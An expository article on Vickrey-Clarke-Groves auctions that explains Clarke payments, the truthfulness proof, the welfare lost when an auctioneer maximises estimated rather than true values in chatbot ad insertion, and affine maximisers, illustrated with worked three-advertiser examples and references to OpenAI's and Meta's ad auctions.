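# Running a VCG auction on estimated welfare: allocation, Clarke payments and the loss against the true optimum

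## The VCG auction and what changes when welfare is only estimated

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction is a sealed-bid auction that can sell several things at once. Every bidder reports what each possible outcome is worth to it. The auctioneer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Economists value the design because a bidder can do no better than report honestly, and because honest reports lead to the outcome with the highest total value. Both properties depend on the auctioneer learning the bidders' actual values from their reports. In some recent applications, the auctioneer doesn't learn those values even when everybody is honest. For example, a company that places advertisements inside a chatbot's answers cannot ask thousands of advertisers what a particular gap between two paragraphs is worth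 to them. It estimates those values from broader bids and its own predictions, then runs the auction on the estimates.

### Slots, values and reports

An auctioneer is selling advertising slots. It shows a fixed number of advertisements, each slot holds at most one of them, and each advertiser gets at most one slot. Bidder i's value for slot j, written w_ij, is the most it would pay to have its advertisement there. Values are private, meaning that neither the auctioneer nor the rival bidders know them. A bidder that wins slot j and pays p has utility w_ij − p, and a bidder that wins nothing and pays nothing has utility zero. Roughgarden (2008), in *Lectures on Combinatorial Auctions*, points out that subtracting the payment from the value is an assumption, which economists call quasilinear utility. It excludes, for example, a losing bidder who cares which rival won.

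Kesselheim (2019), in *VCG Mechanisms*, models an advertiser's value for a search ad slot as one number for that advertiser times the slot's click rate, so all advertisers rank the slots alike. Advertisers may rank slots inside a running text differently, since a place that suits a hotel may be nearly useless to an airline. The values therefore form a full table with one entry for each advertiser and slot, and the best allocation is the matching of advertisers to slots with the largest total value.

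An auction is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), if no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A bidder in such an auction does not need to predict its rivals' bids and has no reason to spend money finding them out. An auction satisfies participation, or individual rationality (IR), if a truthful bidder never ends up worse off than by staying out.

### The two formulas and why they work

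Write w_i(x) for bidder i's actual value for allocation x: this is w_ij if x gives it slot j, and zero if x gives it nothing. Write b_i(x) for the value it reports, and O_i(x) for the sum of the reports of all the other bidders. The auctioneer collects the reports b and chooses the feasible allocation x(b) that maximises the total

b_1(x) + b_2(x) + … + b_n(x).

Bidder i then pays

p_i = max O_i(x) − O_i(x(b)),

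where the maximum runs over all feasible allocations. The first term is the best total the others could reach without bidder i, and the second is what they get in the chosen allocation. The difference is the Clarke payment. (If the auctioneer must show exactly K advertisements, the first term is easiest to read with at least K + 1 bidders, so that K remain when one leaves.)

With a single item, the formula gives the second-highest bid, because that is the value the highest of the other bidders would have received. With more items, payments can differ between winners, as in this two-item example with values from Kesselheim. Bidder 1 values the first item at 5 and the second at 9, while bidder 2 values them at 0 and 5. The best total is 10, with the first item going to bidder 1 and the second to bidder 2. Bidder 1 pays nothing, because bidder 2 would get the second item even if bidder 1 were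 absent. Bidder 2 pays 4, because without bidder 2, bidder 1 would have received the second item, which it values at 9, instead of the first, which it values at 5.

The proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy takes a few lines. Bidder i's utility is its actual value minus its payment, which rearranges to

u_i = [w_i(x(b)) + O_i(x(b))] − max O_i(x).

The last term contains only the others' reports, so bidder i cannot affect it. Bidder i can affect the bracket, but only by changing which allocation the auctioneer chooses. If it reports its true values, the auctioneer maximises the bracket, w_i(x) + O_i(x), over all feasible allocations. Any other report also leads to a feasible allocation, so it cannot make the bracket larger. This holds whether or not the other bidders are honest.

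The same expression shows that a truthful bidder never loses by participating. Bidder i's utility is the maximum of w_i(x) + O_i(x) minus the maximum of O_i(x). The allocation that is best for the others remains available when bidder i takes part, and adding bidder i's value to it cannot lower the sum, so the difference is at least zero. As Kesselheim notes, this step requires nonnegative values. The guarantee would not cover an advertiser whose reputation suffers when its advertisement appears in the wrong place.

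Payments are never negative either, because x(b) is one of the candidates in the first term of the payment formula. A bidder that wins nothing pays nothing, because if the auctioneer's choice gives it no value, that choice is already the best one for the others. Each payment goes from a bidder to the auctioneer, so payments cancel in the sum of everyone's gains, and total welfare is the sum of the bidders' actual values.

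A designer who wants these properties has little freedom over the payments. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives a version of a theorem by Bengt Holmström: under mild conditions on the possible values, VCG is the only direct-report auction with dominant-strategy truthfulness, efficient outcomes and no payments to or from losers. The essay also explains why sellers seldom use VCG. Suppose one bidder will pay $2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences and nothing for a single one, while two others would each pay $2 billion for one licence. The two single-licence bidders win, and each pays zero because the other bidders would get no more value without it. Ausubel and Milgrom trace the zero revenue to the bidder that wants the licences only as a package. Revenue does not collapse in this way when every bidder treats the items as substitutes, as advertisers limited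 to one slot do.

### What Vickrey, Clarke and Groves each added

William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Its argument for bidding one's full value is still the usual one. Bidding lower cannot change the price a winner pays and can only lose the bidder a profitable purchase, and bidding higher adds wins only at prices above what the item is worth to the bidder. For several identical items, with each bidder wanting one, Vickrey set a uniform price equal to the first rejected bid, rather than the more familiar last accepted bid, which leaves a bidder some chance of setting its own price.

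Vickrey also described a scheme closer to the general design, though only for identical goods. A public marketing agency collects supply and demand curves from traders and pays a supplier, for each successive unit, the price that would have cleared the market had that supplier stopped there. No supplier gains by misreporting its curve. But the agency pays out more than it takes in, and Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify the cost.

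Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, studied how a community decides how much of a shared good to buy when each member has a reason to understate its value to him and let the others pay. Clarke divided each person's contribution into a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part depends on the output the community would choose if that person submitted no demand schedule, so he cannot alter it. The variable part covers the move from that output to the actual one, and prices each unit at its marginal cost less what everyone else has said they would pay for it. The Clarke payment in a slot auction has the same structure, with a reference point the bidder cannot change and an adjustment for how its report changes the outcome.

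The third paper, Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973), considers a conglomerate whose head must allocate resources using information that only the unit managers have. A manager paid on his own unit's profit may gain by lying. Groves added to each unit's profit the head's expectation of all the other units' profits, minus a constant, so that each manager's pay rises and falls with the expected profit of the whole firm. Sending accurate information is then each manager's unique best reply when the others also behave optimally. This makes it a Nash equilibrium, a weaker result than the dominant strategy in the modern theorem. The compensation rule already uses an estimate of other people's payoffs, but that estimate is a conditional expectation under known probabilities, which is safer to rely on than a prediction of unknown quality.

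Later writers generalised the constant to any term that does not depend on the bidder's own report. Roth (2025), in *Auction Design*, sets that term to zero in an example where two bidders value an item at 5 and 8. The bidder with the higher value wins and pays nothing, and the auctioneer pays the loser 8, the value the winner reported. Neither bidder can gain by misreporting, but the auctioneer loses money. With Clarke's term, the winner pays 5 and the loser neither pays nor receives anything.

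Roughgarden credits Vickrey, Clarke and Groves with "successively more general versions" of Vickrey's auction. That is fair mathematically but simplifies the history a little, since neither Clarke nor Groves was writing about auctions, and Groves does not list Vickrey among his references. Ausubel and Milgrom say that economists largely ignored Vickrey's discovery for a decade, and that the VCG mechanism then extended it to goods that differ from one another. Advertising slots are goods of this kind.

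### True welfare and proxy welfare

The formulas take reported values as input. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an auction in which the auctioneer cannot get advertisers to report their value for each position being sold. The platform inserts a set number of advertisements into the gaps of a chatbot's answer. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, and the platform combines those bids with its own estimate of how well each category fits each gap. Even when an advertiser bids honestly on a category, the value the platform calculates for a particular gap is therefore only an estimate.

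Let q_ij be the estimate of w_ij that the auctioneer forms when bidder i reports truthfully. True welfare, W(x), is the sum of the bidders' actual values in allocation x. Proxy welfare, Q(x), is the sum of the estimates. The auctioneer wants to maximise W but can maximise only Q. The true optimum, x_W, is the allocation with the highest W, and the proxy optimum, x_Q, is the one with the highest Q. The welfare gap is W(x_W) − W(x_Q), the true welfare lost by maximising the proxy.

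A small example makes the difference concrete. Three advertisers, A, B and C, compete for two slots, and the auctioneer shows exactly two advertisements.

| Advertiser | Actual value, slot 1 | Actual value, slot 2 | Estimate, slot 1 | Estimate, slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Two of the six estimates are exactly right, and the error bound d, the largest absolute difference between an estimate and the actual value, is 1. With two slots and three advertisers, there are six possible allocations.

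| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | True welfare W | Proxy welfare Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 13 | 14 |
| A | C | 14 | 15.5 |
| B | A | 15 | 13 |
| B | C | 13 | 12.5 |
| C | A | 10 | 9 |
| C | B | 7 | 7 |

The true optimum puts B in slot 1 and A in slot 2, for a true welfare of 15. The auctioneer uses the last column and puts A in slot 1 and C in slot 2. That allocation has a proxy welfare of 15.5 and a true welfare of 14, so the welfare gap is 1.

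Errors of at most 1 were enough to change the allocation because they add up across slots. The estimates for B in slot 1 and A in slot 2 are each 1 too low, so the true optimum is valued at 13 instead of 15 and ranks third. The estimates for A in slot 1 and C in slot 2 are too high by 1 and 0.5, so the chosen allocation is valued at 15.5 instead of 14. The true optimum therefore appears 2.5 worse than the chosen allocation when it is actually 1 better. The auctioneer can't detect this from the estimated welfare of 15.5, which is higher than the true welfare of any of the six allocations.

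The changes for individual advertisers are also larger than the total. Before payments, A gains 4 by moving from slot 2 to slot 1, C gains 4 by getting a slot, and B loses a slot it valued at 9.

The loss arises because Q differs from W, not because the auctioneer fails to compute the optimum. In synthetic tests with 100,000 advertisers and 100 candidate slots, Xu and colleagues computed the VCG outcome in about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

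Roughgarden notes that the price formula in an ordinary VCG auction uses bids as proxies for true valuations, which the auctioneer never sees. When bidders are honest, the two are equal. Estimated values, however, still differ from actual values when every bidder is honest, and this difference affects one step of the truthfulness proof. Bidder i's utility is still w_i(x(b)) + O_i(x(b)) minus a term it cannot affect, where O_i now adds up the estimates built from the others' reports. But an honest report makes the auctioneer maximise q_i(x) + O_i(x), which uses the estimate q_i instead of the actual value w_i, and the two sums can peak at different allocations. The standard proof does hold for what Xu and colleagues call proxy utility, the estimated value minus the payment, but advertisers receive the actual value minus the payment.

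Do bidders still have good reason to report truthfully when the auctioneer maximizes a slightly wrong estimate of welfare? What do the payments measure if the charge for keeping B out of slot 1 is based on an estimated loss of 8, when B actually loses 9? In the example, estimates that were never off by more than 1 led to a loss of 1 unit of welfare out of 15. How much can an auctioneer lose with more slots or worse estimates?

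## Writing down the proxy and its error

The small example listed actual values and estimates, but not how either was obtained. A designer should write both as formulas before running the auction, even though it can calculate only the estimates. Comparing the two formulas term by term is the simplest way to find where Q differs from W.

### Stating W and Q

To state W, the designer decides whose values count, in what unit, and given what information. The information is the easiest part to overlook. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) considers a chatbot user who asks about "running shoes". The user runs on either trails or roads and is either a beginner or experienced, with all four combinations equally likely. A seller of professional trail shoes values a conversion at $50. It converts 90% of experienced trail runners, 30% of beginners on trails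 and no road runners, so its average conversion rate is 30% and the advertising slot is worth $15 to it. If the user clicks on a suggested prompt about trail shoes, the average rate doubles to 60% and the slot is worth $30.

Both figures are correct. The slot is worth $15 to the seller given only the query, and $30 after the click. Proxy error arises when the probabilities are wrong. If 40% of these users were in fact experienced trail runners, with 20% in each other group, the slot would be worth $21 before any click, and an auctioneer that still used $15 would underestimate its value by $6.

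Q has the same structure as W, but the auctioneer must either replace each quantity it cannot observe with an average, a prediction, or a function fitted to a few answers, or omit it.

### Four sources of error

An advertiser that bids one price for a coarse category, such as all airline-related text, reports what that text is worth to it on average. The bid can be honest and still differ from the advertiser's true value for every slot on offer. Better forecasting by the auctioneer doesn't fix this error, because the advertiser never reported more specific values.

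When value depends on what a user will do, the auction has to use predictions. In *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025), advertisers report the value of a click, and the platform predicts a click rate for every combination of advertisement and position. The model assumes these rates are common knowledge, so its estimates are exact. In a real auction, the bid multiplies any error in the rate. A prediction one percentage point too high adds 10 cents to the estimated value of an advertiser bidding $10 a click, but only 1 cent for an advertiser bidding $1.

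Fitted functions matter most when bidders want packages. Twenty items can be combined into more than a million packages, and no bidder will put a value on each, so the auctioneer asks about a few dozen and fits a function to the answers. Even if those answers are accurate, the fitted values for other packages may be far off, and a package the auctioneer never asked about can win because the function overvalues it.

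Finally, the objective may leave out an effect. Adding up values slot by slot, for instance, ignores competition between advertisements for the same user's attention. Suppose two advertisements would each get a click 20% of the time if shown alone. A simple sum gives 0.4 expected clicks. Balseiro and colleagues study two models of user behaviour that give lower totals. In the multinomial logit model, the user looks at all the advertisements together and picks at most one, so the total is about 0.33. In the cascade model, the user reads in order and leaves after the first click, so the total is 0.36. The simple sum is too high even though every single-slot estimate is exact. The error bound d does not include this error because it compares estimates with actual values one slot at a time. It also does not include any harm to people whose values the objective does not count, such as users.

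An inexact solver is a different fault, in which the auctioneer has its formula for Q but fails to find the allocation that maximises it. Balseiro and colleagues face this problem in the cascade model, where they can only approximate the best allocation even though they take the click rates as known. An auditor can measure the shortfall by running a slower, better solver on the same estimates, but this won't reveal whether the estimates are wrong. The two faults can offset each other by luck. In the three-advertiser example, a poor solver that stopped at B in slot 1 and A in slot 2 would reach a proxy welfare of only 13 instead of 15.5, but that allocation is the true optimum. Inexact solvers also weaken the case for truthful bidding.

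### Intents and genres

In Xu and colleagues' model of chatbot advertising, the estimates combine coarse bids with predicted probabilities. An answer made of M + 1 pieces of text has M gaps, each a possible ad slot.

The model starts from the user's intent, meaning exactly what the user has in mind on reaching a given gap. The text doesn't settle this. After the transport section of a New York itinerary, a user who has just received a bonus may want a first-class flight, while one on a tight budget may want a coach. Write v_it for advertiser i's value when the intent is t, and Pr(t | j) for the probability of that intent given the text around slot j. The actual value of the slot is the average

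w_ij = Σ_t v_it Pr(t | j).

All values lie between 0 and a top value, v̄ (v-bar).

Nobody can list every intent, let alone bid on it, so the platform sorts intents into a fixed set of genres such as airlines, hotels and food. Each intent belongs to exactly one genre. The coherence of genre g with slot j, written c_gj, is the probability that the user's intent falls in that genre. Let v_igj be advertiser i's average value over the intents in genre g, weighted by how likely they are at slot j. Then

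w_ij = Σ_g v_igj c_gj.

This is still exact, since it only regroups the earlier sum. The platform cannot compute it, however, so it makes two substitutions. In place of v_igj it uses the advertiser's bid on the genre, which for a truthful advertiser is a_ig, its average value for that genre across many contexts. In place of c_gj it uses its own estimate, ĉ_gj. The proxy value is the sum of the genre bids weighted by estimated coherence:

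q_ij = Σ_g a_ig ĉ_gj.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the error from the first substitution with the genre "Airlines", which covers both business-class and economy travel. A low-cost carrier gains a lot from a user who wants an economy ticket and little from one who wants business class. Text about a budget family holiday suggests the user wants economy, while text about a business trip suggests business class. The carrier's bid on Airlines is the same in both places, so the proxy doesn't reflect this difference.

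The three advertisers from the earlier example fit this model. Suppose a user asks how to bring their family on a work trip. Slot 1 follows a paragraph on cheap flights for the children, and slot 2 follows one on hotels near the conference centre. A is a full-service airline, B is a low-cost carrier and C is a booking site. There are two genres, and each advertiser bids its average over its own past placements.

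| Advertiser | Bid: Airlines, Hotels | Actual genre values in slot 1 | Actual genre values in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 2 | 12, 2 | 15, 3 |
| B | 10.5, 0.5 | 11, 1 | 9, 1 |
| C | 3.75, 4.75 | 3.75, 5 | 4, 4 |

In slot 1, the true coherences are 0.8 for Airlines and 0.2 for Hotels, but the platform estimates 0.75 and 0.25. In slot 2, it correctly estimates 0.25 and 0.75. These numbers reproduce every actual value and estimate in the original table. For B in slot 1, the actual value is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 1 = 9, and the estimate is 0.75 × 10.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 8. For slot 2, B's Airlines bid is too high and its Hotels bid is too low, but the two errors happen to cancel, so the estimate is exactly right.

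### Two error measures and a bound on d

Xu and colleagues give each substitution its own error measure. The valuation error, e_V, is the largest difference between a genre bid and the actual value of that genre in a slot, as a fraction of the top value:

e_V = max |a_ig − v_igj| / v̄, over all advertisers, genres and slots.

The coherence error, e_C, adds up the errors in a slot's estimated probabilities and takes the worst slot:

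e_C = max over slots j of Σ_g |ĉ_gj − c_gj|.

Let the top value in the example be 20. A has the largest valuation difference. It bids 14 on Airlines, but the genre is worth 12 to it in slot 1, so e_V = 2/20 = 0.1. The coherence estimates in slot 1 are each off by 0.05, so e_C is also 0.1.

To bound the error of a single estimate, subtract w_ij from q_ij, then add and subtract Σ_g a_ig c_gj. The difference splits into two sums:

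q_ij − w_ij = Σ_g (a_ig − v_igj) c_gj + Σ_g a_ig (ĉ_gj − c_gj).

The first sum is the error from coarse bids. Each bracket is at most e_V v̄ in size, and the weights c_gj are probabilities that sum to one, so the whole sum is at most e_V v̄. The second sum is the error from predicted probabilities. Each bid is between 0 and v̄, so this sum is at most v̄ times the total of the absolute coherence errors, or e_C v̄. Together,

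d ≤ (e_V + e_C) v̄.

For B in slot 1, both sums are −0.5, so the estimate is 1 too low, half from coarse bidding and half from faulty prediction. The bound allows an error of up to (0.1 + 0.1) × 20 = 4, though the actual d is 1. Xu and colleagues' results on incentives and on lost welfare are multiples of this bound.

Their proof groups the terms slightly differently and requires the estimated coherences to sum to one. The version above does not require this, but estimates that don't sum to one still make the bound useless. In Xu and colleagues' prototype, the platform rescales a language model's scores to run from 0 to 1, and Airlines and Hotels both get a coherence of 1 in the same slot. A travel company that bids half of X on each genre then has a proxy value of X, twice any average of its bids. The estimates sum to at least 2, so e_C is at least 1, and the bound permits an error as large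 as the top value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees require calibrated probabilities, which they leave to future deployment. Their comparison with human ratings tests only how well the raw scores rank the options.

When both sets of coherences do sum to one, a short argument halves the coherence term. The differences ĉ_gj − c_gj then add up to zero, because any probability the platform wrongly gives to one genre it takes from another. Subtracting the same constant from every bid therefore leaves the second sum unchanged. Subtract v̄/2. The bids, which ran from 0 to v̄, now run from −v̄/2 to v̄/2, so the sum is at most e_C v̄/2, and

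d ≤ (e_V + e_C/2) v̄.

In the example this lowers the bound from 4 to 3. The platform can tighten the bound further for a particular advertiser because it knows the bids. By the same argument, the coherence part of the error is at most e_C/2 times the gap between that advertiser's highest and lowest genre bids. B's bids are 10 apart, so the limit is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which equals the coherence error in B's estimate for slot 1. An advertiser that bids the same amount on every genre has no coherence error.

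Requiring probabilities to sum to one also limits what coherence can measure. One of Xu and colleagues' scoring methods measures how similar the genre is to the sentences on either side of the gap, then subtracts the similarity between those two sentences as a penalty for interrupting them. That penalty is the same for every genre in a slot. Xu and colleagues mention softmax as one way to turn scores into probabilities, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the penalty cancels out. A platform that wants to avoid bad interruptions has to give them a separate term in Q. It also needs a genre for users who want nothing that any advertiser sells, because otherwise the probabilities imply that every user is a potential customer.

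Both error measures are worst cases, so a single unusual combination of advertiser, genre and slot can determine e_V, even if the genre has only a tiny chance of being relevant in that slot. The platform can't compute either measure from its own data, because e_V depends on values that advertisers never report and e_C depends on the true probabilities.

### When genres work well

A genre bid is accurate when the mix of intents within the genre is similar across slots. Xu and colleagues measure the difference between two slots' mixes by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If this distance is at most e_d for every genre and every pair of slots, then e_V is at most e_d.

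For example, suppose A values a user who wants economy at 10 and one who wants business class at 20. Among airline intents, economy makes up 80% in slot 1 and 50% in slot 2, so the distance between the mixes is 0.3. A's average value for the genre is 12 in slot 1 and 15 in slot 2, a difference of 3. With values between 0 and 20, a shift of 0.3 in the mix could move the average by at most 6. A's bid averages such values over many contexts, so it differs from the value in any one context by no more than the most distant of those values does. The condition therefore has to cover every context behind the bid. Two similar slots in one answer are not enough if the advertiser formed its bid on very different text.

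This condition does not require users within a genre to want the same thing. The airlines genre can include both economy and business travellers, as long as their proportions are roughly the same everywhere.

The platform could also split the genre. If Economy and Business Class were separate genres, A would bid 10 and 20 and its valuation error for air travel would be zero. With one genre for every intent, e_V is zero. But advertisers then have to submit more bids, and the platform has to predict more probabilities. A split can never reduce e_C if the new estimates add up to the old one, because errors that used to cancel inside the broad genre now count separately.

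Xu and colleagues also describe genres as a low-rank approximation of the table of values, which has a row for each advertiser and a column for each slot. The approximation is the product of two smaller tables, one of advertisers' bids on genres and one of genres' coherence with slots. The product's rank, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, is at most the number of genres. The usual assumption in search advertising is that all advertisers order the slots the same way, which amounts to a single pattern.

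The restriction has little effect within a single answer. A table with 20 slots has rank at most 20, so using 100 genres doesn't limit its rank. The restriction starts to matter across thousands of answers, because the bids stay fixed while the coherences change. Statistical methods can find the low-rank table with the smallest total squared error, but using a list of industry categories doesn't guarantee that minimum.

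### How OpenAI sells advertisements in ChatGPT

Chatbot advertising is already a sizeable business, though it does not yet follow this model closely. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's advertising had annualised revenue of $1 billion and tens of thousands of advertisers. The advertisements appear below the answer rather than in gaps inside it.

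According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, the company selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes". Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products may be relevant, but these are not exact keywords and don't guarantee a placement. Each group of ads has its own hints and bid, and OpenAI charges by impression or by valid click. Each bid resembles a genre bid because one price covers a loosely described set of conversations. The 1 November 2026 version of the page also described a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" aimed at both advertiser and user value, but that description was gone by 17 November.

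Bids on ChatGPT ads are moving further from reported values. *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that changes for advertisers using maximum bids would begin on 9 November, and *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* (Southern, 2026) reported that average cost targets would replace those caps. A week later, OpenAI's help page still told advertisers to set maximum bids. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* explains that eligible new ad groups default to automated bidding, in which OpenAI sets and adjusts the bids to get as many results as possible from a budget. A maximum bid can stand in for the value of a click, but an average cost target cannot, since an advertiser happy to pay $4 a click on average may value each click at $10. To compute welfare from targets and budgets, the platform would have to infer values that advertisers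 no longer state.

Some of the selection happens before the auction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a system that searches for possible matches to the conversation, a language model that nominates candidates, and separate checks on relevance and engagement. An auction tool then sets the placement and price. If the search misses a suitable advertisement, that advertisement's bid never counts. This error is more like an inexact solver's than a wrong estimate, because the system did not search all the options. An auditor who examines only the advertisements that reached the auction will not find it.

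## Choosing an allocation rule that keeps truthful bidding optimal

Even with correct estimates, the proof that truthful bidding is optimal in a VCG auction requires the auctioneer to weigh every bidder's report equally and to find the best of all feasible allocations. A designer may have good reasons to do neither. For example, a platform may want to protect its users from bad advertisements, or it may have too many allocations to search.

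To isolate these choices, suppose for now that an honest report gives the auctioneer a bidder's exact values. In the three-advertiser example, the auctioneer then chooses the true optimum, with B in slot 1 and A in slot 2, for a total of 15.

### Bidder weights and outcome scores

An affine maximiser gives each bidder i a positive weight λ_i and each allocation x a score s(x). It chooses the allocation with the largest value of

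s(x) + λ_1 b_1(x) + … + λ_n b_n(x).

An ordinary VCG auction sets every weight to 1 and every score to 0. The designer can choose other weights and scores, but they must not depend on what the bidders report.

The payments have to make each bidder want the allocation that maximises this sum. Write R_i(x) for everything in the sum except bidder i's own term, which means the score plus the other bidders' weighted reports. Bidder i pays

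p_i = [max R_i(x) − R_i(x(b))] / λ_i,

so its utility is

u_i = [λ_i w_i(x(b)) + R_i(x(b)) − max R_i(x)] / λ_i.

The VCG proof now applies because bidder i cannot affect the last term, and an honest report makes the auctioneer maximise the sum of the other two. The participation guarantee also holds when values are nonnegative.

The payment has to include the score of the chosen allocation. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) defines an affine payment that adds up the other bidders' weighted reports but omits the score, although the paper's lemma about bidders' utility depends on it. The formula allows an extra term that depends only on the others' reports, but that term can't replace the score, which changes with bidder i's own report.

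To see what goes wrong with the three advertisers, suppose users like C's advertisements and the platform adds a score of 3 to any allocation that includes C.

| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Total value | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| A | C | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| B | A | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| B | C | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| C | A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| C | B | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The platform now shows A and C. A pays 16 − 7 = 9 and gains 1. C pays 15 − 13 = 2, where 13 is A's value of 10 plus the score of 3.

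If the platform left the score out of the payments, A would still pay 13 − 4 = 9 when honest. But A could claim that slot 2 was worth 9 to it instead of 6. The platform would then choose B and A, and A would pay 13 − 9 = 4 for a slot worth 6, doubling its gain to 2. With the score included, A would pay 16 − 9 = 7 after the same lie, a loss of 1.

The score lowers the advertisers' total value from 15 to 14, which is a loss of welfare if the designer counts only advertisers. If the designer also counts users, and the 3 points measure a real benefit to them, the new allocation is better overall.

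If C instead had a weight of 2 and no score, the platform would again show A and C, but C would pay (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5. Doubling a bidder's weight doubles the effect of each dollar it reports on the allocation, and the payment formula divides its charge by the same factor.

### Meta's ad-quality score

Meta's advertising auction includes an outcome score. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the company multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated probability that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, and also takes the quality of the advertisement into account. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

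total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta, describes the same structure and says that the quality term "reflects the user experience associated with an impression". According to Meta, the inputs include people's responses to the advertisement, such as hiding it, and signs of low quality, such as sensationalised language. Instagram, which Meta owns, tells its users that the highest bid doesn't always win.

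With a single slot, the affine payment formula would charge the winner the highest total value among its rivals minus its own quality score, or nothing if that difference is negative. A winner with a higher quality score would therefore pay less. But ranking advertisements by total value makes an auction truthful only if the payments are based on the same objective. Truthful bidding is also a less natural standard for Meta's auction because advertisers generally set a budget and Meta's software bids for them, as Imana and colleagues describe.

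An inaccurate quality score can worsen the allocation, but it gives bidders no reason to lie, because the proof holds for any scores that don't depend on the reports. An inaccurate action rate is more serious because it makes the estimate of the bidder's own value wrong. On a chatbot platform, a score could serve as the separate penalty for advertisements that interrupt an answer.

Meta also multiplies the bids on some advertisements, including those for housing, to bring the demographic mix of the people who see them closer to that of the eligible audience. Timmaraju and colleagues base the multiplier partly on who has already seen the advertisement, which the advertiser's earlier bids helped determine. Unlike a fixed bidder weight, a multiplier that responds to a bidder's own bids can give that bidder a reason to misreport.

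### Roberts's theorem

In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts proved that, under certain conditions, every rule that payments can make truthful in dominant strategies is an affine maximiser, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of values plus a fixed score for each outcome. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) gives the conditions: there are at least three possible outcomes, the rule can select each of them, and each bidder's value for each outcome can be any real number, positive or negative. Roberts's version allows some weights to be zero, but not all.

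Marchant and Mishra note in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives* that the theorem fails when there are only two outcomes. For example, in a majority vote among three people, nobody can gain by voting against their own preference, but the rule ignores how strongly each person feels, so it does not maximise any weighted sum of their values.

The condition on values matters more for auctions. Mishra and Sen give an example with two bidders, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. The rule behaves like an affine maximiser except when bidder 1 prefers outcome c to outcome b by at least 0.5 and bidder 2 prefers b to c by at least 0.5. It then always selects c, even if bidder 2's preference is stronger. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, but no payments could if values had no limits.

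Auctions restrict values even further, because a bidder that wins nothing usually has a value of zero, whoever else wins. Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, used this to design truthful auctions that sell identical items to two bidders and are not affine maximisers. In these "Triage" auctions, each bidder's prices are much like those of VCG, but some change when the other bidder's value for one item, or for all but one, crosses a set fraction of its value for all the items. With suitable thresholds, welfare can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

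A designer also has more freedom when each bidder reports only one number. *Single-Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (Goel, Karande and Wang, 2010) studies television advertisers whose value for a set of slots is a private amount per viewer times a publicly known number of viewers. When bidders report one number, payments can make an allocation rule truthful exactly when raising a bid never reduces what the bidder gets. An advertiser that bids separately on hotels and airlines reports more than one number, so this simpler test does not apply.

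Roberts's theorem therefore does not prove that a slot auction must use an affine maximiser. The practical reason to use one is that there are few alternatives. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, report that when bidders can exchange only a manageable amount of information, no known deterministic truthful combinatorial auction has a better welfare guarantee than VCG over a restricted set of allocations.

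### Searching a range fixed in advance

If there are too many allocations to search, the designer can choose a smaller set before seeing any reports and find the best allocation in that set exactly. This rule, called maximal-in-range, is fully truthful with VCG payments because the original proof works for any set of feasible allocations.

The set must not depend on the bids. A platform may rule out gaps in the middle of a sentence, but if it rules out the gaps that attract the lowest bids, the proof no longer applies. The same condition applies to a search that shortlists advertisements before an auction. If the search uses descriptions that advertisers supply, they may gain by misdescribing their products even if they bid honestly.

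Both terms of the payment should use the restricted set. Suppose the platform in the three-advertiser example uses no outcome scores and rules out the allocation with B in slot 1 and A in slot 2. It then chooses A and C, for a total of 14. Without C, the best allowed allocation is A in slot 1 and B in slot 2, for a total of 13, so C should pay 13 − 10 = 3. If the platform included the forbidden allocation in the first term, C would pay 15 − 10 = 5 for a slot worth 4. C would still have no reason to lie, but it would lose money by taking part.

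Ruling out one allocation reduced welfare by 1 unit here. The loss can be far larger in auctions where bidders want packages of items. The crudest range contains only the allocations that give every item to one bidder. If the best allocation has three winners, at least one of them contributes a third or more of its welfare, so giving that bidder everything achieves at least a third of the optimum. With 50 winners, the guarantee falls to 2%.

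A better approach is to allocate items in groups. Qiu and Weinberg describe an earlier method that divides the items into chunks and never splits a chunk. With 1,000 items in 10 chunks, a bidder can receive only 1,024 different packages, few enough to ask the bidder about each one. They improve on this method by allowing many different divisions, so that the most valuable items are likely to fall into separate chunks in at least one of them.

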